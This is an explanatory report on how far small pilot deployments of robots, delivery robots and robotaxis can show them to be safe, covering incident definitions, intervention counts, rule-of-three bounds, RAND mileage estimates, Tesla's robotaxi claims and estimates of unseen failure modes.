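# What small pilot deployments can teach about the safety of robots and other physical AI systems

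## What a pilot is and what it records

Physical AI systems are AI-controlled machines that sense and act in the physical world, such as robots, drones and self-driving cars. They usually enter service through a pilot, a deployment that the operator runs partly to learn and limits in number of machines, place, time or task. Examples are a few humanoid robots working on a car assembly line for some months, or fifty delivery robots on a city's pavements. The operator logs hours worked, stops, collisions and occasions when somebody had to help. This log is often the main field evidence available when a company or city decides whether to allow more machines or let them work among the public. Many companies and cities are now making that decision. The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) describes public-facing robots moving from pilots into regular deployment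 under rules that differ from city to city.

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses its title term, a near-synonym for "physical AI", for machines that combine the body of a classical industrial robot, which has little autonomy, with the autonomy of a bodiless software agent such as a virtual assistant. The paper concedes that the term is partly marketing and that the field grew out of ordinary robotics. Still, the combination creates its own risks of accidental harm. A humanoid may fail to predict that a full glass of milk will slide off a tilted table, and a model that learned in simulation may behave differently on a real floor. Roboticists call this second problem the reality gap, and it is one good reason to run pilots.

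The EU AI Act has a close equivalent of the pilot, called "testing in real-world conditions". *Article 3* defines this as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather reliable data and check the system against the Act's requirements. Commercial pilots usually also help companies decide whether to deploy more robots. In November 2026 the logistics company GXO and Apptronik, which makes a humanoid called Apollo, agreed to run new warehouse trials, starting in 2027, to validate safety and technical requirements. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 of them over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). They plan the first deployment for late 2027, at most a year after the new trials begin. The companies will judge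 the trials themselves, although they have an interest in the robots passing.

### Where pilots take place

The most controlled setting is a fenced factory cell, where the robot repeats one task and people stay out while it moves. On an open production line or in a warehouse aisle, robots and staff may share the floor, but the employer still decides who enters and can train them. The robotics company Figure ran an 11-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its Figure 02 humanoids placed sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture, eventually working ten-hour shifts every weekday. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports totals of more than 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts.

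On a pavement, the operator can't control who the robots meet. Chicago's council approved a pilot of delivery robots in 2022. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022) describes small machines that carry restaurant orders along pavements and across junctions, within a short radius of each restaurant. Two companies, Coco and Serve, take part. According to CBS News, their robots go no faster than 5 miles per hour, and the permit requires the companies to report injuries. The degree of human supervision varies even within this one pilot, since CBS News also reports that Serve's robots routinely drive themselves while Coco's do not.

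Robotaxi pilots involve faster, heavier machines. Operators typically geofence the cars, using software to confine them to a mapped area. In California, a company tests with a safety driver at the wheel, then without one, and only then applies to deploy commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the company to test the cars before the first phase in controlled conditions that imitate the roads it plans to use.

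In a home, the person supervising the robot is likely to be a relative or a care worker with other things to do. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) therefore recommends controls that caregivers can use quickly without help from technical staff, and prompts on a large screen when the robot fails to understand speech. It also recommends logging routine events, such as how often the robot docks successfully and how often it responds to speech when nobody has addressed it.

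Pavements, streets, shops and homes are open environments, where the operator does not control who or what the machine meets. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) draw on a combined 42 years of putting robots into such places in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*. They stress that every site is unique and encounters are largely unrestricted. They also think that research groups keep repeating one another's mistakes because journals offer little reward for papers about what went wrong.

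### The terms of a pilot record

The operating domain is the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, including the place, the task, the weather and the people present. A warehouse robot's domain might be limited to dry, level, lit floors, crates under a certain weight and trained staff. California's rules call it the "operational design domain" and include time of day and type of road. Problems are hard to classify when nobody has written the domain down. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) describes robots getting stuck in snow during the Chicago winter and passers-by helping them along. Getting stuck was a robot failure if the operator had declared the robots fit for snow, but if the operator had excluded snow, the mistake was sending them out.

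Exposure is the amount of operation in which an event could have occurred, and the right unit depends on the event. Figure's robots at BMW loaded three parts per cycle, so 90,000 parts make about 30,000 cycles. The unit is cycles for a misplaced part, hours for a motor that wears out, and time with a person within reach for a collision with a person. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a run of 96 robots in which, outside the lunch break, an average of 65 were executing actions at a time. Multiplying 96 robots by the hours on the clock would therefore overstate exposure by almost half. The log of that run covers 9,834 task attempts and includes two robots that succeeded in most of their attempts and two that failed in most of theirs, a difference that fleet totals don't show.

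A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, as opposed to a single occurrence of it. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the example of a valve that "does not open". If a gripper drops ten crates because they are wet, those are ten occurrences of one failure mode. Sorting occurrences into modes requires investigating their causes. On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot shattered a glass bus shelter in Chicago, and the company said that all three of its sensor systems had missed the wall, according to the AI Incident Database's *Sidewalk users*. The failure mode there is "does not detect glass". Two days later a Coco robot also hit a bus shelter, with a similar result, but until someone has established the cause, that crash could belong to a different mode.

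Both crashes were incidents, events in which a system caused harm or damage. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but would have done so under slightly different conditions, as when a robot's arm swings through a space that a worker left a second earlier. Safety professionals often define "incident" more broadly. According to OSHwiki, the term covers both accidents and near misses under ISO 45001, the international standard for managing safety at work. The British Health and Safety Executive's *Investigating accidents and incidents* also counts near misses as incidents. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident", which for physical harm means death or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Because definitions differ, one company may report no incidents and another six when their pilots were equally eventful.

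The count of interventions depends more on its definition than any other count does. An intervention is any time a person, on site or remote, stops, corrects or takes over the machine, for example by pressing the emergency stop or freeing a robot wedged against a rack. Figure counted each time a human had to pause or reset the robot, with a goal of zero per shift. *Habilis-β* (2026), which tests a robot-control model in continuous runs of typically one hour, also counts an intervention when the robot does not finish its task cycle within a set time and the experimenters reset it. A shorter time limit would produce more interventions from the same robot.

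For years, California required companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time a test car left autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine takeovers. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. The state now asks instead for reports of takeovers in response to a system failure, defined as a malfunction that keeps the car from reliably doing its share of the driving. If an intervention log doesn't record reasons, readers can't tell how many interventions came from cautious supervisors and how many from bad robots.

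A pilot also records interventions only when someone is there. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes two small Nao robots that answered visitors' questions at a university help desk for about a month in 2019. A rare but recurring defect in the robots' gesture software appeared after a few weeks, so a two-week pilot might well have missed it. Team members nearby could usually fix it quickly with a reset, but one day it occurred after several hours without supervision, and nobody could later determine when.

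### Three things to want from a pilot

People run pilots to find out which failures exist, how often they occur, and whether those findings hold in an open environment. Each question requires different evidence, so a pilot can answer one well and reveal almost nothing about the others.

One occurrence is enough to show that a failure exists. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* reports that after the shelter crashes, Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, said that the pilot was "serving its purpose", and he had a point insofar as it revealed this failure.

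Calculating an incident rate requires a consistent count of incidents and a measure of exposure, such as miles traveled. According to Government Technology, Coco and Serve logged nearly 30,000 pavement miles in Chicago in 2025 and reported a handful of safety incidents. If a handful means five, the rate is about one per 6,000 miles. But this figure covers only the incidents the companies reported, and it combines minor events with cases like that of a resident who said he tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches.

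The BMW pilot gives outsiders even less information about rates. Figure published the exposure and named the forearm as the part that failed most. As Assembly Magazine pointed out, it did not share data on how well the robots met their targets, which included the number of interventions and correct loading in more than 99% of cycles per shift. Over 30,000 cycles, that loading target would still allow almost 300 faulty loads. Torka, of BMW's press office, writes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the collaboration demonstrated that humanoids can "safely" perform precise, repeatable work in real production, but outsiders cannot check this claim from the published figures.

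Results from a pilot may not carry over to a different robot, task or site. BMW's next step changes both the robot and the task, even within the same plant. Figure 03, a new model, will sort parts in the logistics area instead of loading a welding fixture. In California, developers of driverless trucks need a million test miles before deployment. Up to 400,000 of those can come from elsewhere if the developers drove them in a comparable operating domain and can supply equivalent safety data, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The hard part of applying this rule is deciding which operating domains are comparable.

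### An example pilot

We can put numbers on these questions with a hypothetical pilot. Ten robots move crates in one warehouse for 500 hours each, which takes ten weeks at ten hours a day, five days a week. Their combined 5,000 hours is four times what Figure reported from BMW.

| Entry in the log | Count | On average, one per |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-hours | 5,000 | – |
| Injuries | 0 | – |
| Near misses | 3 | 1,667 robot-hours |
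| Interventions | 40 | 125 robot-hours |
| Interventions of a kind seen only once | 12 | 417 robot-hours |
| Entries by people into the robots' work area | 30 | 167 robot-hours |

The pilot recorded zero injuries, but an injury-free record of this length is still consistent with a fairly high injury rate. The last line is just as important. Robots like these would normally have a safety function, a part whose job is to prevent harm, that detects a person and halts motion. In 5,000 hours it had a person to detect only 30 times, so the pilot provides much less evidence about the risk of striking somebody than about the risk of dropping crates. The 12 one-off interventions also suggest that there may be other kinds of trouble that never occurred during the pilot.

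There are four views in the debate about what such a record is worth. The most sceptical is that 5,000 hours are far too few to show that serious harm is rare, so a small pilot cannot establish that a robot is safe. Others care less about the zero injuries than about the 40 interventions, because they think people can learn how robots actually fail only by using them in the field. A third group holds that the operator must establish safety through design, analysis and testing before the first shift, and should not use the people in the warehouse to find out whether the robot is safe. A fourth group believes that better methods of measurement and statistics can extract much more information from the same 5,000 hours than a count of injuries does.

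## The case that a small pilot cannot show a robot to be safe

The most sceptical view of pilots rests on a short calculation of the highest injury rate that is still consistent with an injury-free record, such as the example pilot's 5,000 robot-hours.

### From zero injuries to an upper bound

Suppose that the robots injure people at a constant average rate of λ injuries per hour, and that one injury makes the next neither more nor less likely. Now cut the pilot into very short slices of time. In a slice lasting d hours the chance of an injury is about λd, so the chance of avoiding one is about 1 − λd. The record stays clean only if every slice passes without injury. Multiplying the chances for all the slices in T hours of exposure gives, as the slices get shorter,

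P(no injuries) = e^(−λT)

Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate is the upper bound. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, so the upper bound is very nearly 3 divided by the exposure. This shortcut is called the "rule of three".

For the example pilot, the upper bound is 3 divided by 5,000 hours, or 0.0006 injuries per hour, which is about one injury in 1,670 hours. If the operator expanded to 1,000 robots, the number that GXO and Apptronik hope to reach, and each robot worked 4,000 hours a year, the fleet would cause about 2,400 injuries a year at that rate.

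The true rate may be far lower. Robots that injured somebody once every 5,000 hours on average would have a 37% chance of finishing a pilot of this size without an injury, and robots that did so once every 50,000 hours would have a 90% chance. The log would show no injuries in either case, or if the robots' injury rate were at the upper bound and the operator had been lucky.

Suppose the operator wants to show that injuries happen less than once per million hours, which for the large fleet would mean at most four a year. That takes 3 million hours without an injury, or 600 pilots like the example. The ten robots would need about 115 years at 500 hours a week. The fleet of 1,000 would need nine months, but then the evidence would come from the deployment it was supposed to justify. Any injury along the way adds to the hours required. With one injury, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, so the operator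 needs over 50% more hours.

The same 5,000 hours are much more informative about common events. The 40 interventions average one per 125 hours, with an upper bound of one per 96 hours. Those two rates are close enough for planning how many staff the robots need. The three near misses average one per 1,667 hours, with an upper bound of one per 645. The sceptical argument applies fully only to events so rare that the pilot records none or almost none.

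### Counting runs instead of hours

When a test counts task runs and each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 20 clean runs, the robot could still be failing 13.9% of the time. After 50, the bound is 5.8%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 clean runs. Twenty clean runs in a demonstration are therefore weak evidence even of ordinary reliability.

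This version suits the safety function in the example pilot, because people entered the robots' work area only 30 times. If the robots halted correctly every time, the upper bound on the chance of failing to halt is 9.5%, so a detector that misses almost one person in ten would still be consistent with the record.

When some runs fail, the calculation needs the full binomial distribution. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test control software that a vendor supplies without revealing how it works. The paper uses an exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, instead of the textbook approximation based on the bell curve, which is unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero. After 20 runs with no failures, for example, the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the robot is certain never to fail.

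### The argument's origin in aviation software

Two papers from 1993 made this case about software that lives depend on, such as the flight controls of an airliner. Engineers' target for such software was about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that the software met this target would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous running on one machine.

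In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined the ways around this obstacle. One was to track how reliability improves as programmers fix faults and extrapolate the trend, but they found that this still required far too much testing. Another was to have separate teams each write a version of a program and use the output that most versions agree on, in the hope that the versions would rarely fail together. This method depended on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli found that confirming this would take as much testing as the original problem.

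In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered an observer who has no particular reason to trust a system before watching it run without failure. That observer should give it roughly even odds of running for the same length of time again without failure. For the example pilot, this means even odds of another 5,000 hours without an injury. The fleet of 1,000 robots would complete those hours in less than half a day.

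*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) makes a similar argument about robots that move among people. Such robots often plan about ten seconds ahead, using a statistical model of where nearby people or cars might go. Published methods typically guaranteed a failure probability no better than one in 1,000 for each planning period. A robot that only just met the one-in-1,000 guarantee could fail about every three hours. The paper argues for a probability of one in 100 million. The example pilot contains 1.8 million ten-second periods, so even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability would be over 160 times that target.

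Extrapolating from ordinary behaviour to rare behaviour can give badly wrong probabilities. Cheng and colleagues tried it with drone footage of drivers on German motorways. They made the task easier by telling the models which lane each car would end up in and by testing them only on situations like those in the training data. A bell-curve model was adequate for deviations that happen about once in 100 cases. For rarer ones, such as a sudden swerve into the next lane, the models they tested often misjudged the probability by several orders of magnitude, and larger data sets did not improve them enough. Motorway traffic differs from warehouse traffic, but the result is a good reason to be careful about inferring how often rare collisions will happen from thousands of uneventful encounters.

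### How many miles a self-driving car would need

The best-known version of the argument is about self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far test cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. By then, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes.

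In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show at 95% confidence that its self-driving cars did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

It is also the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths at all. Measuring the cars' own death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are better than people is harder still. The miles required are

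n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the cars' true rate. The two z terms come from the bell curve. One (1.645) limits the risk of declaring the cars safer when they are not, and the other (0.842) gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the mileage. If the cars were really 20% safer than people, showing it would take 11 billion miles. If they were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion, which would occupy the fleet of 100 cars for almost 10,000 years.

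The mileage falls steeply for less serious events, as Kalra and Paddock's results show.

| What the test miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
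| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo has since reached some of these distances. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously. On RAND's assumptions, that is enough to detect a 20% improvement in injuries or crashes, but short of the minimum for deaths. Waymo covered that distance by running a large commercial service over several years, so its mileage supports the sceptics' narrower point that a pilot is too small.

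California's mileage requirement is small compared with these figures. The state requires 50,000 miles in each phase of testing light vehicles. If a system drove that far without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate would still be 60 per million miles. Human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, and an average driver would complete 50,000 miles without one about 91% of the time. The required mileage therefore can't show that a system is safe, though it can expose a bad one, and it makes sense that the state also demands a safety case.

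Accepting a lower confidence level still doesn't let a small pilot show that a robot is safe. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, the example pilot's upper bound falls to one injury per 7,200 hours, which would still mean about 550 injuries a year in the fleet of 1,000. Relaxing the safety requirement is more promising. Kalra and Paddock point out that a regulator who expects cars to be better than human drivers, but would accept slightly worse ones, could require fewer test miles.

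They also consider their figures optimistic, because they treat the human rate as a known constant. Many crashes go unreported, and the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. A company needs even more miles if it has to estimate the human rate as well as its own.

### Tesla's 380,000 miles

A recent claim by Tesla shows how much difference the calculation makes. The company's AI chief said on an earnings call on 22 July that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles, meaning that no human was overseeing the driving from inside the car, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

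Taken at face value, zero events in 380,000 miles gives an upper bound of 7.9 events per million miles. If a "notable" incident is one that injures somebody, a natural comparison is RAND's figure for human drivers of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. The upper bound is about ten times that rate. Over the same distance, average human drivers would be expected to cause 0.29 reported injuries and would have about a 75% chance of causing none.

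The human figure needs some caution because it dates from 2013, counts injured people rather than crashes, and covers all kinds of American roads, whereas Tesla's service operates in a handful of cities. City streets usually have more crashes per mile than motorways. But even if the right benchmark were twice as high, Tesla's upper bound would still be five times the human rate.

What counts as "notable" matters as much as the mileage. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, summarises four crashes that Tesla reported, which few people would call serious. One robotaxi hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour while a remote operator was driving it, another turned into a car park entrance and hit a metal chain, and two were in collisions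 with reversing vehicles.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the regulator's data. At least six had therefore happened by the earnings call. Six crashes in 380,000 miles is a rate of about 16 per million miles, with an upper bound of 31. Leaving out crashes that were not "notable" lowers the upper bound to a quarter of that.

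Critics can also mix up figures for supervised and unsupervised driving. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reasonably calls the 380,000 miles a small sample, but contrasts the claim of zero incidents with 17 crashes in government documents as of May. Motorhead's count implies that most of those crashes happened while a safety monitor was in the car. They belong with the supervised miles, so dividing them by the 380,000 unsupervised miles would give a meaningless rate.

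Motorhead's own conclusion has a similar weakness. It counts 24 driverless crashes by the end of September, with a jump to nine in August and six in September, and concludes that safety was deteriorating. But it also estimates that the cars had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles by then. About 1.6 million of those miles and 15 to 18 of the crashes came after the July call, a rate of around 10 crashes per million miles, compared with at least 16 before it. The number of crashes rose because the cars drove much more. The rate, if it changed at all, fell, and with counts this small, chance could account for the difference.

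It is also too early to tell whether these cars injure people more or less often than human drivers do. Motorhead's tally includes one driverless crash with an injury in 2 million miles, which gives an upper bound of about 2.4 injury crashes per million miles. The true rate could therefore be well above the human rate of 0.77 or well below it. Even the count of one depends on what is classed as a crash. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online register of incidents, may describe the same case. A robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour in September, and a passenger reported seeking medical care. It is plausible that a regulator would list this as a crash and an operator would not.

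In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate a tighter bound for unsupervised driving.

### Why 5,000 hours may count for fewer

All these bounds assume that each hour or run is an independent trial. GS and colleagues state this condition and meet it by using a simulator, which they reset to a new random starting state before every run. An operator can't do this in a warehouse, where the same robot returns the next morning with the same slightly misaligned camera, to the same aisles and many of the same people, so its second hundred hours partly repeat its first hundred.

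Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the design effect. If each robot contributes m runs, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one robot are (0 for no more alike than runs of different robots, 1 for identical), the sample shrinks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each hour of the example pilot counts as one run, each of the ten robots contributes 500. If ρ is just 0.01, the factor is 5.99, and the 5,000 runs are equivalent to about 835 independent ones. The upper bound on the injury rate then rises from one per 1,670 hours to one per 280.

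Under this formula, each robot can contribute at most 1/ρ independent runs, here 100, however long the pilot lasts, so ten robots can never provide more than 1,000. A hundred robots working 50 hours each would also log 5,000 hours in total, but would provide about 3,360 independent runs. For learning about rare harm, adding robots is therefore better than running the same few for longer, if the individual machines are the main source of likeness. If the likeness comes from the building or from software that all the robots share, extra robots in the same warehouse add little, and the operator needs more sites.

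The figure of 835 is only an illustration, because nobody knows ρ for injuries by warehouse robots. A correlation of 0.01 is also larger than it looks for a rare event, since it implies that a few robots are many times more dangerous than the rest. The design effect is meant for estimating averages, so it is crude for a record with no events. If each robot has its own injury rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a common model for varying probabilities) with the same ρ, the clean record is worth closer to 1,800 independent runs. The direction of the correction is more certain than its size. The uneven results within the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggest that differences between robots can be large.

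Software updates cause a related problem. When Serve's robots drove in Chicago before the bus shelter fix, for example, they were slightly different machines. A strict analyst would restart the count from zero after every update. Keeping the old miles means assuming that no update made anything worse. The more an operator changes its robots in response to what it learns from a pilot, the less of the pilot's exposure strictly applies to the final robots.

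### When the operator chooses where to stop

The calculation also assumes that the pilot's length did not depend on its results. Suppose an operator promises a report once its robots have worked 5,000 hours without an injury, and restarts the clock whenever somebody gets hurt. Robots that injure a person every 1,670 hours on average would have only a 5% chance of completing a single 5,000-hour pilot without an injury. With restarts, they are certain to do so eventually, after an average of about 32,000 hours and 19 injuries. If the report mentions only the final 5,000 hours, readers who apply the rule of three will get an invalid bound on the injury rate.

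Selection among companies has the same effect, even if none of them acts in bad faith. If twenty companies each ran a 5,000-hour pilot with robots that dangerous, on average one would finish with no injuries, and that company would have the most reason to publish. Tesla gave its July figure on a quarterly earnings call, so it did not pick the date to suit the count, but a company can still decide whether to mention its record on the call. Readers can trust a bound more if the operator announced before the first shift how long the pilot would run and which events it would count.

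### What a weak bound leaves open

Proponents conclude that a pilot's operating record cannot, by itself, show that a robot rarely causes serious harm. The arithmetic is hard to dispute for deaths and severe injuries, and every realistic correction for dependence or selective reporting strengthens the argument. The argument applies much less to minor damage or failed tasks, which happen often enough to measure in a few thousand hours.

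A weak bound is not evidence of danger, however. The 2,400 injuries a year are an upper limit at 95% confidence, not a forecast. If the robots in the example injured somebody only once per million hours, the pilot would have had a 99.5% chance of ending without an injury, and that clean record would still have given an upper bound of one injury per 1,670 hours. Robots that injured somebody every 10,000 hours would have had a 61% chance of a clean record, so that result is only about 1.6 times as likely with the safer robots. A clean record is strong evidence against much more dangerous robots, since those that injured somebody every 500 hours would have had about one chance in 22,000 of finishing without an injury.

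The bound is also the same for any machine with the same hours and no incidents, whether it is a small vacuum cleaner or a forklift. Engineers know a great deal about how hard each can hit a person, but the calculation uses none of that knowledge. Advocates of better statistical methods and sceptics disagree mainly about whether prior knowledge and simulation can make up for the shortage of pilot data.

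Kalra and Paddock still suggested that pilot studies might be an essential step towards understanding self-driving cars before widespread use. Developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability, and regulators would revise the safety requirements as results came in. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty about the cars to remain whatever methods developers used.

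## The case that only work in the field reveals how robots fail

Five thousand hours are too few to measure the rate of a rare injury, but they are enough to reveal most of the types of failure that occur every few weeks. People who favour early deployment think this is the main reason to run a pilot. Engineers can test in advance only for failures they have thought of, and they may not have thought of many of the failures that matter in a warehouse or on a pavement.

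### What 5,000 hours are likely to reveal

Suppose that a failure mode occurs once every M hours on average, at random times. The chance that the operator sees it at least once in T hours of exposure is

P(seen at least once) = 1 − e^(−T/M)

which is one minus the chance of a clean record in the sceptics' calculation. In the example pilot, the chance is 99% for a failure mode that occurs every 1,000 hours, 39% for one that occurs every 10,000 hours, and 0.5% for one that occurs every million. The rule of three also works in this direction. A failure mode has a 95% chance of turning up if it occurs about three times per pilot on average, which here means once every 1,670 hours.

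Finding failure modes that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many operating hours. The ten robots would need nearly two years to log 50,000 hours, while a fleet of 1,000 would need less than five days. This speed is the main attraction of deploying early and widely.

How much a pilot improves the robots depends on how their failures are distributed across failure modes. Imagine two models of robot that each fail once every 1,000 hours on average. The first has five failure modes, each occurring on average every 5,000 hours. A pilot of 5,000 hours would reveal about three of them, and fixing those would prevent 63% of failures. The second has a hundred failure modes, each occurring on average every 100,000 hours. The same pilot would reveal about five, and fixing them would prevent only 5% of failures.

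Some failures also occur only under conditions that extra hours of operation don't provide. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a cluster of Coco robots blocking a pavement one Monday morning. The company said an error had made several of them reroute at once as they left their station. A pilot with a single robot could have run for years without this failure. Similarly, a ten-week summer pilot can't reveal how robots cope with snow.

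### How much remains unseen

An operator can use the log to estimate how much trouble it has yet to discover. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the British wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If n interventions include f₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, then

P(next intervention is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

The example pilot had 40 interventions, and 12 of them were of a kind seen only once, so the estimate is 12/40, or 30%. This works because an intervention removed from the log at random has a 12 in 40 chance of being different in kind from all the other 39. Its kind would then be new to someone who had seen only those 39, and the next intervention should be of a new kind about as often.

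The robots needed help once every 125 hours, so a new kind of problem should appear about every 417 hours, or slightly more than once a week for ten robots that together work 500 hours a week. Even if the operator permanently fixed every kind of problem in the log without causing new ones, it would prevent only about 70% of future interventions.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 interventions. If five kinds of intervention had each occurred exactly twice, for example, a standard approximation would give a 95% range from 9% to 51%. The estimate also assumes that future interventions come from the same mix as past ones, which stops being true when the operator moves the robots to another building, updates their software or starts a new task.

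Another assumption is that the interventions are independent. *Sobi* (2021) describes a patrolling service robot that restarted a software component ten times in less than three minutes during one deadlock. If ten of the example pilot's 40 interventions came from a single burst like this, the operator should count them as one. That would leave 31 interventions, 13 of them one-offs, and raise the estimate to 42%.

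The result also depends on how finely investigators sort the incidents in the log. If they decided that six of the 12 one-offs belonged to just two kinds of trouble, three to each, the estimate would halve to 15%. The estimate covers only trouble that led somebody to intervene, and it doesn't measure severity, so the next new kind could be as minor as a jammed gripper or as serious as a crushed hand.

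### Long runs in museums, offices and care homes

Researchers have put mobile robots among the public for short periods since the 1990s. RHINO guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn for six days in 1997, and Minerva did the same job at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History for two weeks in 1998. RHINO's sensors could not detect the museum's glass cases, so its builders marked them on its map by hand. Roboticists therefore already knew about this problem when a Serve robot drove into a glass bus shelter 29 years later. A good checklist might have prevented the crash, which makes it weaker evidence for early deployment.

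Robots in rougher places broke down often. In *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field*, Carlson and Murphy (2005) combined ten studies of ground robots in search and rescue and military work, and found an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. At one failure every 20 hours, the example pilot would give its operator 250 failures to study.

The best long-term record from this period comes from wheeled robots that checked fire exits in a security company's offices and guided visitors in an Austrian care home. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) report in *The STRANDS Project* on four deployments in 2014 and 2015, totalling 104 days and 116 km. They counted a run as continuous until the system failed beyond recovery or needed an unplanned visit from an expert.

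In 2014 the team aimed for 15 days and managed seven. The 36 runs that year lasted 28 hours on average, and most failures came from software that crashed or froze. After the team made the software more robust, the seven runs of 2015 averaged almost nine days, and the longest lasted 28 days. A decorator ended one of these runs by switching the robot off. Bugs in the team's software ended two, and faults in components the team had not built ended the other four. The 28-day run, for example, ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a problem that a firmware update later fixed.

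The robots also got stuck often during these runs. In 2015 they made 2,288 recovery attempts, of which 900 succeeded. Because a single episode could involve many failed attempts, the 900 successes better indicate how often the robots were in trouble, which was about once every 100 minutes, nights included. Driving the motors harder to get off a carpet was the least effective method, working in 16 of 263 attempts. If the bumper touched something, a cut-off stopped the robot, which then had to ask somebody nearby to push it clear. A "continuous autonomous run" could therefore include many interventions by office staff or residents.

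Average run length rose almost eightfold between the two years, which is good evidence that the team learned a lot from the first deployments. But a few weeks of continuous running in a laboratory might also have revealed that the software froze. The decorator is a better example of something the team could only have encountered in a working building.

### Humanoids on car assembly lines

Figure's pilot at BMW, which used two robots according to Assembly Magazine, led to a change in the robot's design. The forearm failed most often. It packs motors, wiring and electronics into a tight space that is hard to cool. In the next model, Figure removed the moving cables and a circuit board that relayed messages to the wrist, and connected the wrist motors directly to the main computer. By the formula above, 1,250 hours give a 95% chance of revealing any failure mode that occurs at least once every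 417 hours, so it makes sense that the pilot exposed this weakness.

The same account contains no information about injuries, near misses or contact with people, and the output figures are also hard to interpret. BMW's line required a cycle of 84 seconds, but dividing 1,250 hours by about 30,000 cycles gives 150 seconds per cycle. Outsiders can't tell whether the robots spent the extra time waiting for the line, whether they were slow, or whether some of the hours were spent on tests.

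TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) describes a three-hour trial of two humanoids installing self-tapping nuts at a car plant run by Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars. eWeek's *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* gives a production cycle of 76 seconds and Xiaomi's published success rate of 90.2%. Three hours at that pace is about 142 cycles. If each cycle counted as one attempt, there were about 14 failures, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 94%.

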